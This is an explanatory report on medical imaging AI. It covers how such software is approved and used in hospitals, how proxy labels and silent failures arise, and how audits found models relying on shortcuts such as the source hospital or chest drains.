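# Medical imaging AI in use: proxy objectives, silent failures and effects on clinicians

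## How imaging AI is built, approved and used in hospitals

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and other medical images, usually to help a clinician find disease or rule it out. Most current products use deep learning, in which developers feed a neural network many thousands of images, each paired with an answer, and adjust the network until its outputs match the answers. Hospitals use it to look for cancers, strokes, fractures and collapsed lungs. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, usually still makes the decision.

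Hospitals face three problems with this software. Developers have to train a model on something they can measure, such as the wording of old radiology reports, and a model can do well on that measure without learning to recognise disease. A model that worked when it was installed can get worse later, for instance after a scanner upgrade, while its outputs look the same. Clinicians are responsible for catching the software's mistakes, but its presence may change how they read images.

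### One mammogram, from scanner to biopsy

When a woman with no symptoms attends breast screening, a machine X-rays each breast, and the manufacturer's processing turns the detector readings into an image. The image depends on the make of machine and its settings, and the AI model has little else to work from. The hospital's image archive sends a copy to the AI software, and the model converts the pixels into a score, for example between 0 and 1. A high score means that the image resembles the training images labelled "cancer". The score is not necessarily a probability, so 0.7 need not mean that 70 out of 100 women with that score have cancer.

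The software flags images that score above an operating threshold, often chosen by the vendor. A radiologist looks at the mammogram, with the screen showing whether the software flagged it, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, usually more X-ray views and an ultrasound. If something still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a biopsy, a small tissue sample that a pathologist examines under a microscope. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. Like the women who were not recalled, they return for routine screening one to three years later, depending on the country.

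Each training image comes with an answer, called its training label. For mammograms, developers can take labels from biopsy results and later screening rounds, which are close to the truth but arrive late. Few people who have a routine chest X-ray have a biopsy, so developers have often taken those labels from radiologists' reports, and the model then learns to predict the report. Awais and Rehman (2026) point out in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* that clinical labels can be imperfect, delayed, subjective or inconsistently recorded. Such a label is a proxy objective, a measurable target used to train or judge a model that stands in for what clinicians want, in this case to know whether the patient is ill.

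### Counting hits and misses

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. The practical meaning of both figures depends on how common the disease is, and breast screening involves only about 8 cancers per 1,000 women. The table shows results for a hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used to screen 10,000 women.

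| | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 992 | 1,064 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,928 | 8,936 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Only about 1 in 15 of the model's flags is right, so a radiologist who works with it has good reason to dismiss most of them. More than 99.9% of unflagged images are free of cancer, largely because 99.2% of the women had no cancer to begin with.

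Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 95%. False alarms fall from 992 to 496, and missed cancers double from 8 to 16. Which setting is better depends on how many needless recalls a screening programme will accept for each extra cancer it finds. Awais and Rehman warn hospitals not to treat the vendor's setting as the best one everywhere, since disease prevalence and tolerance for false alarms vary from place to place.

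Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it would not change if a new scanner raised every score by 0.1, even though the number of flagged cases might double.

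Two further measures describe the whole programme, radiologists and software together. The recall rate is the share of screened people called back for further tests, and a clinic knows it within weeks. The other measure counts interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Some interval cancers grew after the screen and some were visible on it. Counting them takes a year or more and requires matching cancer diagnoses to old screening records, so a programme finds out about extra false alarms sooner than extra misses.

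### Five jobs, and who would notice a mistake

How much a wrong output matters depends on what the hospital uses the software for. Most of the detection software authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supports a clinician's decision and does not make the primary diagnosis, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, an article on US radiology regulation. The kind of support still varies a lot.

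The oldest task for imaging software is marking suspicious spots, which computer-aided detection products did in the 1990s. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image, and does not allow it to replace a radiologist's own review. A radiologist can check a mark and decide that the tissue is harmless. When the software fails to mark a cancer, only the radiologist is in a position to notice, and has to find the cancer unaided.

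Other products score a finding that the radiologist has already picked out. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA treats this as a separate task that needs its own tests. Errors in these scores are harder to catch, because a radiologist can inspect a lump but can't see from it that a score of 0.3 should have been 0.6. A biopsy would settle the question, but a low score may help persuade the radiologist not to order one.

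Triage software sorts the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a reader. Under the US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, such software notifies clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not point to a place in the image or remove a case from the queue. The normal standard of care remains the default for every patient. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung, but does not reorder the queue, according to the clearance document republished by Innolitics. If triage software misses a stroke, a radiologist should still find it when the scan's turn comes, but the patient will have lost time. The radiologist may have no reason to record that the software missed it. A less direct risk, according to Awais and Rehman, is that alerts draw attention away from unflagged scans.

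Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently and send disagreements to a third reader or a panel. Software can replace one of the two. If it disagrees with the remaining radiologist, someone still has to resolve the disagreement. But if both miss the same cancer, the error goes unnoticed until the cancer is diagnosed between screening rounds (an interval cancer) or found at the next round. Two radiologists can also miss the same cancer, so the important question is whether a radiologist and the software do so more often.

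Some AI software can report normal images without a human reader. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, examine this use for the United Kingdom, where it is currently illegal because a human must sign off every report. In the European Union, the company Oxipit has obtained the first approval for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. Developers set the threshold for calling an image normal very cautiously. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivity above 99% and specificity between 28% and 67%, so the software clears between about a quarter and two thirds of normal images and leaves the rest to radiologists.

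The doctor who ordered the X-ray is then the person most likely to notice a mistake, but only if the patient's symptoms do not fit the report. Hospitals normally check reporting quality through discrepancy audits, which compare one radiologist's report with another's reading. Nash and colleagues observe that these audits stop when software replaces the radiologist. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the images that the software classified as normal. That would work, but the sample would have to be large, because serious misses should be rare at such high sensitivity.

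Software that drafts radiology reports may be next. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to its tool for drafting chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation does not allow Aidoc to sell the tool. Mesko (2026) found in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI.

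### Approval in the United States and Europe

A US manufacturer usually reaches the market through a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the law. FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* explains that the manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a similar one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that it is at least as safe and effective. In 2026 FDA refused to exempt four types of radiology software from this step. A device of low to moderate risk with no comparable device on the market can take the De Novo route, which creates a new category. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, with their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. In Europe, a product needs a CE mark, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to supply clinical evidence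 and monitor the product prospectively. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that neither the evidence nor the monitoring data is public.

Clearance through equivalence can still require testing. For products that mark spots, FDA's 2020 order requires manufacturers to show that the device improves readers' performance. The test set must include enough cases from important patient groups and types of imaging equipment to give an estimate for each. The 510(k) route does not usually require a trial that follows patients to see whether they do better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search of trial registries and the literature for every AI device, in all specialties, that FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3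 had an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) gives the most complete recent count of AI devices on FDA's public list. By the end of June 2026, the list held 1,614 authorisations, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology, including 254 from 2025. All but 18 of the radiology entries went through the 510(k) route. One new device category can lead to many later clearances. In 2018 FDA created such a category when it granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery, and it has since cleared 85 more devices in that category from 27 manufacturer groups.

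These totals overstate the number of separate products because each new version can add an entry. Alshahrani merged the repeats and counted 878 distinct radiology devices. About a quarter of the full list consists of scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI, which typically sharpens the picture or positions the patient and does not assess disease. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use any of these products.

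European figures are older and cover a narrower set of products. Antonissen and colleagues found 173 CE-marked radiology AI products in a product register in March 2023. Two thirds had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36% of the products on sale in 2020. Only 31% had a paper that went beyond technical performance and accuracy to study, for example, the effect on radiologists' decisions, patients or costs. By August 2024 the same register listed 222 products, 213 of them certified, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology*.

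### Failing without an error message

A silent failure is a loss of performance that triggers no error message. The AI's scores still arrive on time and fall in the usual range, but more of them are wrong, and nobody is alerted. Hospital software often fails more visibly. The program crashes or the score column stays empty, so someone calls the IT department, and clinicians read images without the AI until the vendor repairs it.

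A model can miss many more cancers with little change in the number of flags, as the invented model in the table shows. Suppose its sensitivity drops from 90% to 70% and its specificity stays the same. Among 10,000 women, it now misses 24 cancers instead of 8, but total flags fall only from 1,064 to 1,048. In a clinic that screens 100 women a day, flags fall from 10.6 a day to 10.5.

Harrison.ai, the Australian company behind the 2026 exemption request, argued that users of detection software readily notice changes that affect safety. Carey reports that FDA rejected this argument. A patient's true condition is often unknown until the software's output has already contributed to a wrong diagnosis, and a physician cannot tell for certain whether a flag on a screening mammogram is true or false without a biopsy.

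FDA had required less in 2020. A commenter on its draft order for marking software had asked it to also require data from clinical use after approval, periodic retraining of users, and a defined quality check that the software kept performing as expected. FDA declined all three. It cited nearly 20 years of experience with these products and the absence of any device reports about them in the previous ten years, and it kept its general power to order surveillance where certain conditions are met. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the software worked well, because one would also expect no reports if it sometimes worked badly and nobody could tell.

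Awais and Rehman consider it unrealistic for hospitals to establish the correct diagnosis for every image after the software is installed. They propose checking only cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed, alerts with serious consequences, and missed diagnoses that came to light as safety incidents. Disagreements are the easiest to collect, but they cannot include a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed.

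## Theory: why a model can score well on the wrong task

A test score measures how closely a model's outputs match the labels in a test set, but a hospital wants to know whether the model will find disease in its own patients. A good score can mislead the hospital in three ways. The labels may not record who was ill. The model may match the labels by using something other than signs of disease. And the hospital's scanners, patients or definitions may differ from the test set's.

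### What the label records

The large public collections of chest X-rays mostly take their labels from written reports. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced one with 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital, along with a program that searches each report for 14 observations. The program marks an observation as positive, negative or uncertain, and leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. Developers typically turn the blanks into negatives, so a finding that the radiologist left out is labeled as absent. One of the 14 labels is pneumonia, which doctors diagnose from symptoms and other tests as well as the image.

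Radiologists leave many visible findings out of their reports. For *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists re-read 2,160 X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. They confirmed an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, but the labels mined from the reports were positive for only 14 of these. In 55 of the missed cases, the original radiologist had written that the heart was not enlarged, and in the other 1,011 the report did not mention enlargement. Radiologists in acute care tend to report on the problem that brought the patient in, and a heart that has been large for years may not be relevant to it.

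That result is probably near the extreme. The sample left out portable X-rays and patients who went to intensive care, and the same labels did better for fluid around the lung. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 Stanford studies. Radiologists made one set from the images alone, and one radiologist made the other from only the summary section of each report. The image readers found 151 enlarged hearts, and the report reader marked 101 of those as negative. Some of the 101 were mentioned elsewhere in the report.

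Reports also contain findings that the image alone does not support. In the same 500 studies, the report reader marked fluid around the lung in 65 cases where the image readers saw none. The radiologist who wrote the report often had earlier X-rays to compare, and could write that the fluid had shrunk to a trace when a reader with only the new image would have called that image normal. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes about 1,000 chest X-ray studies, of which 194 had an abnormal report but an image that reviewers considered normal.

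Some apparent label errors are ordinary disagreements between experts. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from each of the Stanford and Boston collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. In about a fifth of cases, one accepted the label and the other rejected it, so no set of labels could have matched both radiologists' judgments.

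Language models can now read reports much better than the older programs did. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 24,434 chest CT reports. It agreed with 96.4% of the existing labels, and when radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72. This method corrects labels that misstate a report but can't recover findings the report leaves out, so even a perfect reading of the Boston reports would have missed those 1,011 enlarged hearts.

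Even a complete report records an opinion. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguish kinds of label by whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photo of a mole could change a dermatologist's rating of it as "suspicious", but not a biopsy result. A model trained on the rating learns to imitate the dermatologist, including any mistakes. If the test set uses the same kind of label, the model's correct answers count as errors whenever the dermatologist was wrong.

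Biopsy labels have a different weakness. Doctors biopsy moles that look suspicious, so a collection with biopsy results contains few harmless-looking moles and may lack the cancers that looked harmless. Developers can sometimes find a label that doesn't depend on an expert's judgment. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point to a research model that predicts from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reports.

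### One mammography system, two sensitivities

In cancer screening, the label also depends on how long researchers wait before counting a woman as healthy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 women in the United Kingdom, where screening is every three years. The study followed the women's records for 39 months, long enough to include the next screen. The system's sensitivity was 0.541 for all cancers diagnosed in that time and 0.913 for cancers that the original screen had found. The table shows how these figures are related. Its counts of flagged cancers are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

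| When the cancer was diagnosed | Cancers | Flagged by the system | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 876 | 800 | 0.913 |
| Between screens | 336 | 84 | 0.250 |
| At the next screen | 789 | 198 | 0.251 |
| Any time in 39 months | 2,001 | 1,082 | 0.541 |

The higher figure measures agreement with the radiologists who read the mammograms at the time. The system flagged 91% of the cancers they found. By this definition, the radiologists' own final decision has a sensitivity of 100%, because a cancer they missed does not count as a cancer. The definition also treats the system's flags on 282 later cancers as false alarms, which lowers its specificity from 0.943 to 0.941, the figure Kelly and colleagues report.

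The lower figure is the share of cancers found over 39 months that the system had flagged at the start. No reader could reach 1.0, since some of those tumours were too small to see or did not yet exist. The figure is more useful for comparing readers of the same images, and the first human reader scored 0.437. However, it slightly overstates the system's performance, because a flag counts as correct if the woman later had cancer, even if the system marked the wrong spot. The system had marked the right spot in 58% of the flagged cancers that appeared between screens.

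Two vendors could quote 91% and 54% for identical software. A buyer who sees only the percentages cannot tell that the difference comes from the follow-up.

### Matching the label without recognising the disease

Even when every label is correct, a model can learn the wrong thing, because training rewards any rule that reproduces the labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions.

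At least three rules fit the training images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the images favours that rule. Networks tend to learn whichever rule is easiest, and once a simple rule works, the usual training objective provides little pressure to learn another. Collecting more images from the same source does not help much, because they contain the same pattern.

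In medical imaging, a model can rely on which hospital an image came from, just as it can rely on position. Hospitals differ in their scanners, in the markers they place on images and in the share of their patients who are ill. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise the hospital and could use its disease rate to make predictions. A made-up example shows how well a model can score using this alone.

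Hospital A supplies 300 diseased and 700 healthy images, and hospital B supplies 20 diseased and 980 healthy images. The classifier uses only the source hospital, giving every image from A a score of 1 and every image from B a score of 0.

In the AUC calculation, each pair of one diseased and one healthy image counts as 1 if the diseased image scores higher and as 0.5 if the two tie. The 320 diseased and 1,680 healthy images form 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 pairs.

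| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | Correct order | 294,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie | 105,000 |
| B | B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | Tie | 9,800 |
| B | A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | Wrong order | 0 |
| All | All | 537,600 | | 408,800 |

The pooled AUC is 408,800 / 537,600, or about 0.76, which would seem respectable for an early result. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 and the classifier is useless to a doctor there.

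Developers usually check a model by setting aside a random part of the data before training. Here that check would miss the problem. A random 20% of the images would contain about 200 from each hospital, with about 60 diseased images from A and 4 from B. Those proportions match the full dataset, so the AUC would again be about 0.76. Keeping each patient's images on one side of the split prevents the model from scoring well by recognising individual patients, but it doesn't remove the difference between the hospitals. To detect the problem, the developer would have to calculate the AUC separately for each hospital, or test on a third hospital that supplied no training data.

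Few real models would rely on the hospital alone, and a partial shortcut is harder to spot. Suppose a model has some real skill, with an AUC of 0.80 within each hospital, but always scores A's images above B's. It gets full credit for the 294,000 pairs in the first row and 80% of the credit for the 229,600 pairs in which both images come from the same hospital. Its pooled AUC is 0.89, which would not prompt anyone to look for a problem.

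### Equal scores, different models

In the example, knowing the hospital improves the test score unless the signs of disease alone settle every case, so any well-trained model will tend to learn the wrong rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. It argues that models also fail because of underspecification, which means that a training procedure could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One of those models may be sound, but the developer cannot identify it from the test score, and which model the developer gets depends on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the training.

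They tested this on two research models built with clinical use in mind. The first detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera that had supplied no training images. The ten AUCs were more spread out on the new camera than on the standard test set, and by more than the smaller sample would explain (287 images against 3,712; p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly the same relation between score and actual disease on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different relations on the fifth.

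The second experiment compared the accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on different skin types. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall. The extra variation was statistically significant for one skin type (p = 0.03) but not for the three others tested. D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory. One significant result out of four is weak evidence, and the retinal experiment provides stronger evidence.

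The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the problem is underspecification, a developer can train several models and keep one that also passes a stress test, an extra test for a particular weakness such as poor accuracy on images from an unfamiliar camera. If the shortcut also raises the score on the standard test, retraining on the same data is unlikely to help. The developer has to change the data, for instance by making the proportion of images that show disease the same for each hospital.

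### Encoded in the model, or used by it

Researchers who suspect a shortcut often begin by checking whether the model contains information about the cue. A deep network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a score. To test whether the features contain information about a patient's sex, for example, researchers leave them unchanged and train a new last layer to predict sex. If the new layer succeeds, the model encodes sex. Glocker and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model relies on sex to detect disease, because the original last layer may not use that information.

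To show that a model relies on a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed such a test, called ShorT, in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lung, each with a side task that strengthened or weakened its information about the patient's age. If the versions with more information about age perform less equally across age groups, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

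The researchers repeated this with training data in which patients with fluid were about 11 years older than those without, and with data in which the ages matched. This let them compare models that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of around nine years. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age in the models trained on the skewed data, and by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data. The researchers could not have identified which models had the problem by measuring how well they encoded age.

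ShorT tests for shortcuts that make a model less fair, so it could miss one that harms all groups equally. If researchers can add a cue to an image or erase it, as with a pen mark beside a mole, they can test for a shortcut more directly by editing the image and checking whether its score changes.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how well the features of six general-purpose image models predict 24 patient characteristics with how much the detection of findings relies on those characteristics. They removed each characteristic from the features as far as a linear formula allowed, then retrained the last layer to detect ten findings. The features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with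 an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.018, the largest drop for any characteristic.

The subtraction was incomplete, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97. The heart failure result does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, because heart failure often causes the fluid and enlarged heart that the models were meant to detect. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that encoding age, race or sex leads to unequal performance. That may be true of the models it examined, but the balanced models that Brown and colleagues trained encoded age and were almost perfectly fair.

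### When the hospital differs from the test set

A model can be trained on good labels, learn no shortcuts and still do badly in a new hospital. The hospital may be able to fix this by moving the operating threshold if the model still ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. If the ranking has got worse, no threshold will restore the old performance.

A change in how common the disease is doesn't affect how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, provided that the disease looks the same in both places, but it does change the share of flagged patients who are ill. For a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity, that share is 79% in a clinic where 30% of patients are ill and 16% where 2% are, so the old threshold may produce more false alarms than the staff will tolerate. Castro and colleagues call this prevalence shift and note that developers can correct for it if they know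 the new rate. However, a clinic with more disease may also see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, and then the ranking changes as well.

A change in the images can make the threshold wrong or change how the model ranks patients. If it raises all scores by the same amount, only the threshold is affected. Kelly and colleagues saw something close to this when they ran the mammography system on live cases. Its AUC held steady, but it flagged too many women until they raised the threshold. If a hospital replaces one of its two scanners and only the new one raises scores, a healthy patient on the new scanner can outrank a sick patient on the old one. Separate thresholds for the two scanners would solve that. No threshold helps if the new images blur the detail that the model needs.

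The meaning of a label can also change, so that the same model outputs are judged by a different standard. One hospital may count any trace of fluid around the lung as a finding, while another counts only a large amount. A model that ranks patients by the amount of fluid can work at both hospitals with different thresholds. Changing the threshold may not be enough if the two labels measure different things. For example, a model trained on reports may have learned to rank patients by how likely a radiologist is to mention an enlarged heart, and that ranking need not match the size of the heart. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy for changes in labelling other than relabelling some or all of the data.

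Moving a model to another hospital usually involves several of these changes at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that models from Duke University performed worse on mammograms from two other sources. The patients differed in age, and cancerous masses made up 36 of 78 in the Duke test set, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a commercial collection. The commercial collection had only two benign masses, so the AUC there depends almost entirely on how the model scored those two images.

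In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images. They could confirm that 173 of these studies, about a quarter, tested the model on independent outside data. Only 10 reported whether the model's scores matched the actual frequency of disease or how uncertain its outputs were.

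## Audits of trained models: the shortcuts that were found

The best-known audits of imaging models date from 2018 to 2021, and another got wide press coverage in 2024. In a typical audit, researchers noticed that a model did worse on some group of images and then worked out which cue it had relied on. They mostly tested research models, often ones they had trained themselves, but one melanoma classifier they tested was already on sale.

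### Recognising where an X-ray came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, following the design of CheXNet, a well-known research model. The 158,323 images came from three US institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's patient care network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Mount Sinai had many inpatients too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. The program that read its reports also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

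The researchers trained one model on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana. The 0.931 overstated the model's skill, so the lower score at Indiana doesn't mean the model lost that much skill there. Its AUC was only 0.805 on new images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. As in the made-up example of hospitals A and B, the pooled score also rewarded the model for ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

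The difference would matter in a clinic. In the pooled test, with the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the model correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia. When the threshold was set separately for each hospital to catch the same share of cases, the model correctly cleared 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH.

The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, which differed between hospitals. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

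Developers can't avoid this just by using one hospital's images. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used the machine as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

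Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia models used this information by varying how useful it was. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
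|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the model scored on their images. When the rates were the same, the model scored about as well on Indiana's images as on those from the two hospitals. This is the study's best evidence that the models used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images were labelled as pneumonia. The researchers built all these models for the study, not for use on patients.

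An extreme version of the same problem appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some developers took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. A model that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited models of the kind that researchers had proposed for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Research groups had published instructions for making their models but not the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The auditors therefore designed a representative model and trained hundreds of variants.

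The models did well on held-out images from the original collection and much worse on images from elsewhere. Accuracy fell by half, according to a news release from the University of Washington's Allen School, where the auditors worked. The auditors then looked for the cues with saliency maps, heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image influenced the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, and others text, arrows or the corners of the image. The auditors got firmer evidence by swapping the printed text between a positive and a negative image, which showed that the models' performance depended on the text. Models trained on a second collection, whose images all came from one region, also did worse on outside images, although the auditors had expected that collection to be safer.

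These were research models, but the Allen School reports evidence that several hospitals deployed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models. It was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was rare or non-existent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, but he said that complete information about their deployment was unavailable.

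A 2023 follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, confirmed the problem and showed that it depends on how people collect the data. It tested whether differences in sharpness or contrast could separate positive from negative images. They could in COVIDx, the public collection behind COVID-Net, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. The test did not look for text markers, so those three collections may still contain other shortcuts.

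A model can be unreliable even when all its images come from one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model on one institution's images and got an AUC of 0.76. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over an overlapping but longer period.

### When the cue is a treatment

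In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or fully collapses. The condition can be life-threatening. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues audited a research model that detects pneumothorax and other findings on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. A radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The model's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched earlier published results, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

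The shortcut probably arises from follow-up X-rays. A patient arrives with chest pain, and the first X-ray shows a collapsed lung and no drain. A doctor diagnoses a pneumothorax and inserts a drain. The hospital then takes more X-rays to see whether the lung is expanding again, and the reports on those images still mention the pneumothorax. One patient can therefore supply one positive image without a drain and several with a drain, all correctly labelled.

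A network trained to detect collapsed lungs can match most of its training labels by finding the chest drain used to treat the condition, which is easier to see than the faint edge of a partly collapsed lung. The test set has the same mixture of images, so the model performs well on it. In an emergency department, however, the patients who most need a diagnosis have not been treated, and the model gives them lower scores because they have no drain yet.

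Suppose a model flags 95% of pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) in patients with a chest drain and 60% in patients without one. In a test set of 100 pneumothoraces, 80 with drains, it flags 76 + 12 = 88. The developer reports a sensitivity of 88%, but it is 60% among new patients, who don't yet have drains. Flagging the 76 treated patients helps them little, because their doctors already know about the collapsed lung.

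Testing the model at another hospital might not reveal that it relies on drains. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so the model could score equally well at any of them. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models relying on common medical practice might transfer well and still have little clinical use. To detect the problem, an auditor has to score treated and untreated patients separately.

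The drain may not explain the whole gap. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so the untreated cases may include more small ones, which are harder to see. Either way, an AUC of 0.77 is a problem for a hospital that wants to find new cases. The exact size of the problem is uncertain because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If every comparison had used the same images without pneumothorax, the AUCs for the two groups would average about 0.91, not 0.87.

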